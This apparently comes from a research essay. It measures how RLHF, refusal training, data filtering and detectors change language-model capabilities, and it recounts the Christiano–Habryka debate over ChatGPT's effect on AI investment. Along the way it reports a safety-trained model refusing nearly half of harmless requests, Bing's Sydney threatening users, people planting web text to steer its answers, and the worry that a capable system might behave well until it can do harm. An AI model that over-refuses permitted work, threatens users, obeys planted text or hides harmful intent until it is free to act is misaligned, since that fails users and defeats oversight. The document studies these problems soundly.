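Even on the right tasks, the scoring can mislead. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, studied models that did better on multiple-choice questions from other subjects after reinforcement learning on mathematics. A program usually marks such tests by looking for the answer in a particular place, often inside a formatted box. On one question about average speed, the original model got no credit for a correct answer written in a sentence, while the trained model got a point for putting the same answer in a box. Lyu marked the same outputs again with a program that accepted either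 form. For four pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each, the average gain fell from 22.5 percentage points to 4.0, so 82 per cent of the original gain came from the format. For a larger pair trained by another recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format. RLHF also changes how models present their answers, so ablations of it can have the same problem.

A researcher can also measure at the wrong stage of training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) found that two low-compute measures taken on base models did not reliably predict which model would be best after post-training. It therefore compared the models after giving each one an identical run of supervised fine-tuning.

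Most researchers can afford ablations only on small models, and the effect may be different on large ones. In the experiments by Wen and colleagues, the advantage of the best new optimisers fell from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026), which studied a change to one of these optimisers, found that a poorly tuned baseline had inflated the benefit about tenfold, but the small benefit that remained grew with model size. That trend is based on only three sizes, all tiny by commercial standards. Still, if some effects shrink with scale and others grow, researchers can't use a simple rule to correct the results of small ablations.

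Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, show how much small ablations can miss. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from a small model one at a time, they could account for less than a factor of ten. They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more at larger scale, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than the older design it replaced to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a more demanding level. By extrapolation, the gap at the largest scales of 2017 was about 77 times.

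They also found that multiplying the gains from the individual innovations predicted a 21.7-fold improvement, but all of them together gave only 7.9-fold. Two techniques may do part of the same job, so that removing either one lowers performance slightly but removing both lowers it a lot. So a laboratory that ablates its safety techniques one at a time and finds that each makes almost no difference can't conclude that the techniques together make almost no difference.

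### Studies that could reach the indirect part

Researchers can't vary W themselves, so to learn about the indirect part they have to find cases where it already varies. In a *natural experiment*, an outside event causes one group to get a technique that another group gets later or not at all. One candidate is the chatbot that Microsoft launched in its Bing search engine in 2023, which behaved much worse than ChatGPT. The researcher must assume that the groups would otherwise have fared alike, which is a strong assumption for two products from different companies.

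Epidemiologists have ways to check this assumption. Halloran describes a study of COVID-19 vaccination in Israel that matched 596,618 newly vaccinated people with similar unvaccinated ones. For roughly the first ten days, before the vaccine could have had much effect, infections rose almost identically in the two groups, which suggests that the matching had worked. After a cholera vaccination campaign in Zanzibar, researchers found that vaccinated people did not have less diarrhoea from other causes, so the vaccinated were probably not just healthier or more careful. Similarly, if investment in AI rose after a safety advance, one could check whether it was already rising before the advance and whether investment in unrelated technologies rose just as much.

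Economists use *event studies* to measure how markets respond to news. If a company's shares rise 5 per cent on the day it announces a safer model, and their usual relationship to the market predicts a rise of 1 per cent, economists attribute the other 4 percentage points to the announcement. This assumes that the news was a surprise, that nothing else important happened that day, and that investors were reacting to the model's safety rather than its other features. The last assumption is the weakest, since companies rarely announce a safety technique without a product. Event studies also measure the effect in money, so converting it into weeks of acceleration requires another estimate.

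For tools and ideas, a researcher can trace citations from a safety paper to later work on capabilities, much as economists trace knowledge through patents. She has to assume that people cite what they use, but they cite some papers out of courtesy, and companies that keep their methods secret may use an idea without citing anyone. Citations also don't show whether an engineer who used the paper would soon have had the idea without it.

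Career records can show how many graduates of a safety programme went on to build more capable models, but not how many would have done so anyway. One solution is what Halloran calls the regression discontinuity design. If a programme ranks its applicants and admits the top 50, numbers 50 and 51 are probably much alike, so a difference between the later careers of people just above and just below the line is probably due to the programme. Few people are near the line, so the estimate would be imprecise unless it combined several years of applicants. Interference would also distort it. If number 50 gets a job at an AI company that number 51 would otherwise have had, the comparison shows one more person working on capabilities when the total hasn't changed.

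## Measured effects of safety techniques on model capabilities

When researchers test a model before and after applying a safety technique, they usually find that its general capabilities have fallen or barely changed. RLHF is the main exception, though much of the gain comes from getting the model to use abilities it already had. The losses vary widely. In two recent experiments, the same set of safety examples lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 27 points and another model's by about 2.

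Correlations between safety and capability scores across different models, such as those in *Safetywashing*, are not evidence that safety techniques directly affect capabilities, because they don't come from testing the same model before and after applying a technique.

### RLHF in 2022 and 2023

The first detailed measurements used models that are now long out of date. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, which was made by applying supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF to GPT-3, OpenAI's base model at the time. The models had 1.3, 6 and 175 billion weights. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' outputs. The team then compared each InstructGPT model with GPT-3 on public tests of reading, translation and common sense.

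RLHF alone lowered many of these scores. Mixing in updates during RLHF that trained the model to keep predicting ordinary pretraining text reversed most of the losses. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter versions, prompted with a few worked examples.

| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
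| Reasoning about figures in a passage (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| Judging whether one text implies another (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

With the pretraining text mixed into training, the largest remaining loss in the table is about three points, in translation. This fix worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5 and the finished InstructGPT scored 15.2. Most of that drop happened before RLHF, during supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the score to 15.8.

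Measured gains also depend on the baseline. On HellaSwag, the finished InstructGPT beat GPT-3 by 3 points and the supervised version by 8. But RLHF alone beat the supervised version by only 2 points, so most of the 8-point gain came with the pretraining text added to RLHF. That text also doubled the training time, although the whole RLHF run still needed less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.

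The contractors nevertheless preferred the answers of the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the full GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many. The small model was less accurate on all five tests in the table. On HellaSwag, for example, it scored 55.9 against 79.1. (OpenAI had hired and instructed these raters, so their choices may differ from those of its customers, who supplied most of the prompts.)

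Preference ratings and benchmark accuracy can move in opposite directions partly because they cover different tasks. The customers asked the model to write something in nearly half of their prompts, and asked for ideas in another 11 per cent. Only about 6 per cent of the prompts were requests to classify a text or answer questions about a passage, the tasks that many public benchmarks test.

A benchmark prompt also shows the model what form the answer should take, which a customer's question usually doesn't. Ouyang and colleagues gave the large versions of GPT-3 and InstructGPT a short program and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options and stopped. InstructGPT explained the list in a sentence, though not quite correctly. GPT-3 could answer the question and did so about half the time, but most people would prefer the model that reliably attempts an answer.

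Raters can also reward habits that make answers worse. OpenAI told its contractors to favour answers that admit uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this taught InstructGPT to hedge. When they asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found that the effect of RLHF on capabilities depended on model size. They compared models of up to 52 billion parameters before and after RLHF on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text prediction. RLHF lowered the average score of the small models. For the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised the average when the prompt contained no worked examples and left the average about the same when the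 prompt contained some. This was consistent with an earlier Anthropic paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), which found that modest alignment interventions did not compromise the performance of large models.

Model size can't fully explain why RLHF hurts some models and helps others, because RLHF alone hurt even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, including on HellaSwag, where Bai and colleagues' large models improved. Bai and colleagues suggest that their human feedback may have suited the large models better because it came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models.

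A programming experiment helps explain what the gains from RLHF consisted of. Researchers took models that had been further trained on Python code and gave them RLHF that involved almost no code. The larger models then wrote correct programs more often. But the original 52-billion-parameter model did slightly better than its RLHF version when its prompt included a couple of code examples. An ablation would show the effect of RLHF here as a capability gain, although a user could have got as much from the original model with a better prompt.

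Bai and colleagues warn that rigid tests can give misleading results after RLHF, because RLHF narrows the range of text a model is likely to write. Their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to continue "The CEO was a" with a gendered word, so a bias test that compares the probabilities of such words would mostly measure noise.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice sections of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 per cent and the RLHF model 74.0 per cent. Scores rose on some exams and fell on others. The comparison excludes essays and other free responses.

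Post-training noticeably worsened GPT-4's calibration. The base model's confidence in an answer generally matched its chance of being right, but the post-trained model's confidence matched much less well. Hendrycks classifies calibration as a safety goal, so in this case a technique that developers use for safety did not change capability and made one aspect of safety worse.

### Losses from training reasoning models to refuse

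Much of the recent work concerns reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which every refusal follows the same kind of short, fixed thought, and SafeChain, which has long chains of reasoning.

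Before safety training, the model averaged 63.4 per cent on three maths and science tests and gave harmful answers to 60.4 per cent of a set of harmful questions. SafeChain training cut harmful answers to 30.8 per cent and the average score to 56.3 per cent. DirectRefusal training, which took ten minutes on eight chips, cut harmful answers to 0.8 per cent but lowered the average score to 32.5 per cent. That is below the 40.8 per cent the underlying model scored before it was trained to reason.

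One plausible reason for the difference is that a model trained only on short, fixed reasoning learns to reason briefly about everything. Another is that the safety data resembles some models' own writing more than others'. SafeChain came from a relative of DeepSeek-R1, and when Huang and colleagues used it on a different 32-billion-weight model from the same family, the science score fell by only one point. However, that model also did not become as safe as the others, as its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent.

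Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested the resemblance idea on a version with 7 billion parameters. They had the model rewrite each safety example in its own words, then trained it on the rewritten examples. If a rewrite was too long or drifted into commentary on the task, they used the original instead. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8 on four reasoning tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on three datasets lowered the average to 18.5, 40.7 and 21.1. Fine-tuning on the rewritten versions lowered it to 48.7, 44.1 and 42.3, and the model remained about as safe as with ordinary fine-tuning.

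So a large part of the loss came from the wording of the examples and was avoidable. A loss of 9 to 15 points remained. But Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could teach the model to refuse, which suggests that much of the training was unnecessary.

Some of the scores Xie and colleagues report may reflect the test setup more than the model's ability. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the reasoning model scored 28.7 before any safety training, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of similar size, scored 57.4. Xie and colleagues limited each answer to 5,000 tokens, including the working, so the reasoning model may often have reached the limit before finishing.

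Both teams used supervised fine-tuning on safety data alone, which a commercial developer probably wouldn't do. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to make R1 more helpful and harmless while also refining its reasoning. These results are therefore good evidence that careless safety training can badly damage a reasoning model, but weak evidence of how much capability a leading company's models lose through safety training.

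### Little loss of accuracy, but more refusals

The training in *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) was closer to commercial practice. It used reinforcement learning, with another language model grading whether the reasoning addressed safety, whether the reasoning and answer were free of harmful content and consistent with each other, and whether the answer offered useful advice. It also included mathematics, programming and other reasoning problems.

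In addition, they altered the training algorithm so that the safety updates would not undo the model's reasoning. At each step, let S be the change to the weights that would most improve safety, and R the change that would most improve reasoning. If S · R, the inner product of the two, is negative, the changes pull against each other. The algorithm then replaces S with

S − ((S · R) / (R · R)) R,

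which removes the part of S that opposes R. For a model with only two weights, suppose R is (1, 0) and S is (−2, 3). The inner product is −2, and the corrected safety change is (0, 3). It still moves the second weight in the direction that safety requires, but leaves the first weight alone. The correction works exactly only for very small steps, and the possible damage to reasoning grows with the square of the step size.

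The average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge changed from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion weights, from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion, fell from 86.6 to 85.3 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. The main comparison for DeepSeek-R1 includes no mathematics or programming tests. Some individual scores changed more than the averages did. For example, the 7-billion-weight model lost 6 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and small gains on the other tests offset less than half of that loss.

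Much of the protection seems to come from the ordinary step of mixing in reasoning problems. When Sun and colleagues removed those problems, the score on LiveCodeBench fell by 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 points when they removed the correction to the algorithm instead. Either change lowered the score on MATH-500, a mathematics test, by 2.5 points.

The safety training harmed users more than these scores suggest. Sun and colleagues also tested harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a computer program. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 per cent of them, and the safety-trained model refused 47.7 per cent. Adding harmless examples to the training reduced this to 22.3 per cent, still nearly five times the original rate. The model that kept its reasoning ability was apparently the one trained without those examples, which refused nearly half of the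 requests, because the safety scores reported with the accuracy results match that version's. A mathematics test doesn't detect these refusals because its questions don't resemble harmful requests.

Sun and colleagues also retested STAR-1, one of the datasets Xie and colleagues had used. Supervised fine-tuning on it lowered the MATH-500 score of their 7-billion-parameter model from 92.8 to 90.4. In Xie and colleagues' experiment, STAR-1 had lowered the score of a different model of the same size from 81.4 to 54.3. The size of the drop clearly doesn't depend on the dataset alone, but the exact reason for the difference is unknown because the models, and perhaps the training settings, differed.

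*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause. "Inevitably" is too strong, given the results for models with 1.5 and 14 billion weights. The survey is more moderate about remedies, reporting that merging models was the best of several ways to reduce the losses from RLHF, though a slight drawback remained.

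### Filtering dangerous material from the training data

Developers can also remove dangerous material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The baseline model learnt from unfiltered text. For the others, the team listed terms from documents on dangerous biology and flagged training documents containing at least two of them. The strictest version discarded all flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining data. A milder version used a small classifier to keep some of the harmless ones in the last stage of training. Every model trained on the same number of tokens, 550 billion, so the filtered models repeated a little of their text.

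The filtered models knew much less about dangerous biology, and O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated capabilities. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computation needed for training. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subjects, over ten times as much as models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. The team decided not to use a rival method called TAR, which had made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities in earlier work.

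This is a proper ablation of pretraining, which is rare because it is expensive. But the models were weak even for their size, because the team stopped training once the baseline could answer half of a set of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. They also had no instruction training. The result therefore doesn't show whether filtering would harm the advanced biological reasoning of a much stronger model. Filtering also didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

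Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They found that filtering individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. Filtering also became more effective as models grew. For their largest models, a developer would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach the same level of medical ability with filtering as without it.

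To decide which tokens were medical, they used sparse autoencoders, an interpretability tool that separates a network's internal activity into more recognisable features. They then used the resulting labels to train classifiers that take little compute to run. Here interpretability directly affected a model by helping to remove an ability on purpose. Whether that counts as a loss of general capability depends on the subject removed. A chatbot that knew no medicine would be much less useful to most people, but few would miss the details of how to make a virus more infectious.

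### Detectors that leave the model unchanged

The anomaly-detection plot by Hendrycks and Mazeika is a good example of a safety gain without a capability gain. Researchers commonly score a detector by the chance that it rates a random anomaly as more unusual than a random ordinary input, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Some methods in the plot raised this score with little change in the classifier's accuracy.

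This is possible because a detector needs only a measure of how unusual an input looks, and researchers can often calculate a better measure from the same network without changing its weights or answers. The plot uses ImageNet accuracy as its only measure of capability and covers image classifiers rather than language models, so it may miss other changes.

Bai and colleagues recorded a language model's internal activity on ordinary requests for help, calculated the average and the usual spread, and measured how far the activity on each new request fell from that pattern. This let them reject most strange and harmful requests, even with few or no harmful examples to learn from, and it worked better in larger models.

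Companies can also screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs with separate classifiers. These leave the model unchanged but can lower the whole product's score by blocking good answers. They must run on every request, whereas a developer filters the training data only once.

### Gains

After safety training, Sun and colleagues' smallest model scored 72.0 on HumanEval, a programming test, up from 65.2. The training included programming problems, so the safety rewards may not have contributed to the gain. Training the same model on the reasoning problems alone would test whether they did.

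The large gains all come from RLHF, and they are mostly in doing what people ask. In 85 per cent of comparisons, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3. This fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples, so prompting could supply part of the improvement but far from all. The contractors also preferred InstructGPT to the supervised version of the same model about 73 per cent of the time, although the two mostly differed only modestly in benchmark accuracy.

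On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers to 69 per cent of the questions, against 25 per cent for GPT-3. The gap was much smaller, at 32 against 24 per cent, when the prompt also told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain.

Following instructions better doesn't always make a model safer. When the models were explicitly asked for offensive text, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 0.40, compared with 0.29 for GPT-3, because RLHF had made InstructGPT better at following that instruction too.

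Among these techniques, refusal training and RLHF can have sizeable direct effects on general capabilities, while detectors have almost none and data filtering mainly affects the subjects it targets. Refusal training can reduce capabilities, but developers can largely avoid this by choosing and mixing their data well. Whether RLHF has a large direct externality depends mostly on how general capabilities are defined. It does if they include helpfulness and carrying out clear instructions, as they do on Hendrycks's list. If they include only knowledge and reasoning, the 0.3-point difference on GPT-4's exams is a better measure of its effect.

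## From human-feedback training to ChatGPT and investment

RLHF raised GPT-4's average exam result by only 0.3 points. Some people still think it sped up AI progress considerably, because it made ChatGPT a product that the public wanted and OpenAI could sell, which drew investment into AI.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Two months later Paul Christiano, who had led much of the company's early work on RLHF, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. Both men gave estimates in weeks during the exchange, which is rare in this debate.

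### Why safety researchers developed RLHF

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI is to have people rate its actions by how much they expect to like the consequences, then train it to take the actions they rate highly. He expected this to cause problems eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to correct. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical for more mundane reasons, so they took no interest in the deeper problems. He wanted to get the simple method working so that people would start fixing its flaws.

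Safety researchers did much of the work of bringing RLHF to market. When Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017, he considered simulating human feedback with an algorithm, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that real feedback would be more convincing. A team started by Geoffrey Irving then applied RLHF to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Christiano later took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for commercial use, and some of his colleagues began putting it into OpenAI's products.

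Christiano nevertheless thought they had done little to speed up AI. He wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He also argued more generally that safety researchers' accidental contribution to capabilities should be a small part of total progress, because they are a small part of the field, they aren't trying to accelerate it, and adding more people to the same research brings diminishing returns. Christiano accepted that there could be exceptions, and Habryka thought ChatGPT was one.

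### What made ChatGPT popular

Habryka thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, so he was "very confused" by Christiano's view, coming so soon after ChatGPT's success. He later attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

Christiano replied that OpenAI had also improved the base model considerably between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT. He gave even more weight to the product around it, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to ordinary users, whereas its earlier models were for programmers, and had made it easy for anyone to try. Most people had not noticed how good language models had become since 2020, or even how good GPT-3 was, so ChatGPT astonished them. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used only supervised fine-tuning on good conversations.

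OpenAI offered programmers two versions of GPT-3.5 that allow a rough comparison of training methods. It trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference. Other commenters had mixed impressions. One, who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year, noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to 002 but was much less sure of one from 002 to 003. Another had found 002 unimpressive in small, informal Turing tests, but on ChatGPT's first day he thought it was clearly better at dialogue.

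OpenAI may have trained the two versions on different data, so a clear gap between them might not be due to RLHF. Version 002 had also learnt from human feedback. According to one commenter, OpenAI fine-tuned it on the model outputs that people rated highest. If "RLHF" covers any training on human ratings, both versions had it, and the comparison can't show how a model would perform without it. If it means reinforcement learning against a reward model, programmers could already get much of what people liked about ChatGPT without RLHF.

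Habryka doubted that supervised fine-tuning could have produced ChatGPT. He thought that writing enough good training examples would have taken much more work, and that the result would have been harder to control in detail. In particular, OpenAI would have found it harder to stop the chatbot from saying controversial things, which he considered the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Christiano answered that OpenAI had certainly written such examples for InstructGPT, and that such examples allow finer control than ratings do. In his view, earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their base models were far weaker.

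InstructGPT's raters preferred the RLHF version to the supervised one about 73 per cent of the time, so people could notice the difference RLHF made. But that difference is unlikely to have attracted most of ChatGPT's first users, since few of them had ever tried a language model. Habryka's argument is stronger as a claim about what a company is willing to risk releasing, and a few weeks later he found an example.

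### Bing's Sydney

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known internally as Sydney, insulted and threatened some users after its launch in February 2023. Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Gwern was right, Microsoft had spent a few months on the next best alternative to RLHF and ended up with an "economically unviable" product. In that case, RLHF would have determined whether a company could sell its chatbot.

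This is a weak natural experiment because Gwern was only guessing about the training and Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways too. It could search the web, and users planted text for Bing to find in order to steer its answers. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, a stronger base model than ChatGPT's. The training data may also have been poor. One commenter pointed out that Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though he believed neither had been through RLHF.

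Habryka agreed that bad data was a plausible explanation but remained sceptical. He offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix Sydney with more supervised training and no RLHF, its failures would still be substantially worse than ChatGPT's. "Economically unviable" was his own early judgement, not a financial result. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the product running.

Gwern argued more generally that average scores on ordinary test questions may be a poor guide to how much money a model will make once malicious users get hold of it, because a company's losses depend on the worst things the model does. Versions 002 and 003 could therefore differ only slightly in accuracy but greatly in commercial value.

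Suppose two chatbots each answer 80 per cent of benchmark questions correctly, but one abuses the user in 1 conversation in 10,000 and the other in 1 in 10 million. A test with 1,000 questions would most likely show no difference. A company with a million conversations a day would average 100 abusive ones a day with the first chatbot and one every ten days with the second. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can't settle the commercial question from the ablations of RLHF, even if those ablations measure average ability perfectly.

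Another commenter guessed that RLHF is only modestly better than supervised fine-tuning at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely by how well it avoids bad answers. This would reconcile most of what Christiano and Habryka had observed. But it applies less to some products because, as someone replied, a user who asks for five answers and keeps the best one hardly cares how bad the worst is. RLHF would then matter most for public chatbots from famous companies and much less for programmers' tools.

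### Whether others would have used RLHF anyway

If another team would soon have used RLHF, Christiano's work brought ChatGPT forward only by however long that team would have taken. Habryka thought another team was unlikely to have done so quickly. When ChatGPT came out, no capabilities-focused laboratory except OpenAI and Anthropic had set up its own RLHF system, and he did not count Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument.

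Christiano replied that John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, so Christiano expected Schulman would have done the same thing or something equally good. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the project if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF was removing an obstacle to commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organisations that Christiano's circle had not influenced. Christiano doubted Schulman would have stopped, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

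A harsher critic argued that Christiano's work achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters a lot, and that this is the main effect anything has in most of science and engineering. Timing matters for both the benefits and the harms, since starting early gives safety researchers more time to study RLHF's flaws and gives companies a product sooner.

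Christiano acknowledged that most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected some of it to give interesting results with fairly small models, but had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suit smaller models. He found this the most compelling argument that the work on RLHF hadn't had much impact.

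### From ChatGPT to 10 billion dollars

Habryka estimated that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. Investment in AI also depended on OpenAI's existence, decisions at Google, the success of transformers, GPT-3 and much else. He thought that if each of these were credited as generously as Habryka credited ChatGPT, their effects would add up to far more variation in investment than there was.

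Habryka then showed where his number came from:

- He guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, of which about $100 billion went to start-ups and other new organisations and the rest was spending by companies such as Google and Microsoft.
- He thought that investment varies by about 50 per cent from year to year, and that about half of this variation depends on which products succeed. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
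- To be responsible for $10 billion, ChatGPT would have to account for between 8 and 20 per cent of that amount.

He thought this was about right for what was by far the biggest AI product in years. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Habryka had not expected anything so extreme and raised his estimate of its impact by half.

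Christiano had not realised that Habryka was counting so much as AI investment. Once he saw the total, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2 to 5 per cent. He also corrected the arithmetic in Habryka's favour. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't have to add up to any fixed total. If investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion, its variance is 100² = 10,000, in squared billions. A cause that moves investment by $10 billion contributes 10² = 100, so 100 such causes would account for all the variance, and ChatGPT would need to explain only 1 per cent of it.

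A third commenter thought the total was inflated. If four large companies each invested $50 billion in 2023, and each employee cost $900,000 in salary and equipment, each company would have needed about 55,000 people for AI, out of a total workforce of only 100,000 to 200,000. He guessed that the large companies together had invested about $50 billion. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for new organisations gives $150 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of nearly 7 per cent. A smaller total makes ChatGPT's proportional effect larger if the $10 billion stays the same, but his doubts about how fast companies can spend money apply to that figure too.

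### From investment to weeks

Christiano guessed that a general rise of 2 to 5 per cent in investment would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI) by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the rise lasted only one year. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work that people can. He estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks, though he said he had not thought about it much.

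Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He started from the same $10 billion but thought this money would do three to five times as much to speed up AGI as other AI spending, because much of it would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had hugely affected the race between companies, and expected the first increase in investment to lead to further ones.

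A simple formula can test these numbers. Suppose that the pace of progress grows with the square root of computing power, so that four times the computing power doubles the pace. If developers have a fraction x more computing power for one year, they gain

52 × (√(1 + x) − 1) weeks.

With x = 0.02 the time saved is 0.5 weeks, and with x = 0.05 it is 1.3 weeks. The calculation assumes that computing power rises in proportion to investment within the year, with no rise in chip prices. It also assumes that computing power returns to its old path afterwards, and that the pace of progress when AGI arrives is the same as in 2023. If the pace has doubled by then, developers would make the same progress in half the time, so the time saved would be half as large.

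The result agrees well with Christiano's figure for a single year. Other assumptions give very different answers, as the following table shows.

| Assumption | Time saved |
|---|---|
| 2–5 per cent more computing power for one year | 0.5–1.3 weeks |
| The same, but pace rises in direct proportion to computing power | 1.0–2.6 weeks |
| The same as the top row, but the extra money counts three to five times as much | 1.5–6.1 weeks |
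| 2–5 per cent more computing power throughout a period that would have lasted ten years | 5–13 weeks |
| Ten years, and the extra money counts three to five times as much | 15–55 weeks |
| GPT-4 would have had the same effect as ChatGPT 15 weeks later | 1–3 days |

Habryka's multiplier alone doesn't bring the estimate to 8 weeks in a single year. Reaching 8 weeks also requires the increase in investment to last longer. If it lasts ten years, the multiplier brings the estimate to between 15 and 55 weeks, mostly well above his own. The square root is also only an assumption, but changing it affects the estimate less than changing how long the increase lasts.

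The bottom row is based on another of Christiano's arguments. He thought that the gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do would have closed eventually, probably when GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, 15 weeks after ChatGPT. An extra 2 to 5 per cent of computing power for those 15 weeks would save only a few days.

Christiano suggested asking how many dollars ChatGPT moved forward, and by how much time, but this approach doesn't always support his smaller estimate. Suppose investment was about to grow sixteenfold, and ChatGPT started the whole boom 15 weeks earlier than GPT-4 would have. If the pace of progress grows with the square root of investment, it eventually quadruples. Developers miss 15 weeks of work at the old pace, which they can make up in just under 4 weeks at the final pace, so the net saving is about 11 weeks, within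 Habryka's range. This is probably too high, because the supply of chips, electricity and engineers also limits a boom, and a popular chatbot can't bring all of these forward equally. Still, the two men could agree on everything up to the $10 billion and differ greatly over how many weeks ChatGPT saved, depending on whether it added a single sum of money or started a period of growth.

Both estimates are also for ChatGPT, not for RLHF. If RLHF was responsible for half of ChatGPT's impact, Habryka's estimate for RLHF would be 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano's would be a small part of his 1 to 4 weeks, since he thought supervised fine-tuning would have had a very similar effect.

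### Whether the lost weeks matter

Christiano thought avoiding RLHF would have given safety researchers little extra useful time, because two effects would cancel most of the benefit of the delay. If people underestimate AI for longer, they invest less now but can expand faster from a lower starting point once they realise their mistake. He considered it significantly better for the first training runs of world-changing AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion, presumably because a cheap run leaves more room for a sudden jump in scale. He also expected most effective safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so weeks gained in 2023 would be worth less than weeks gained later. One commenter objected that it would be better still if everyone decided not to rush ahead later either, and that advanced systems help reckless people as well as safety researchers.

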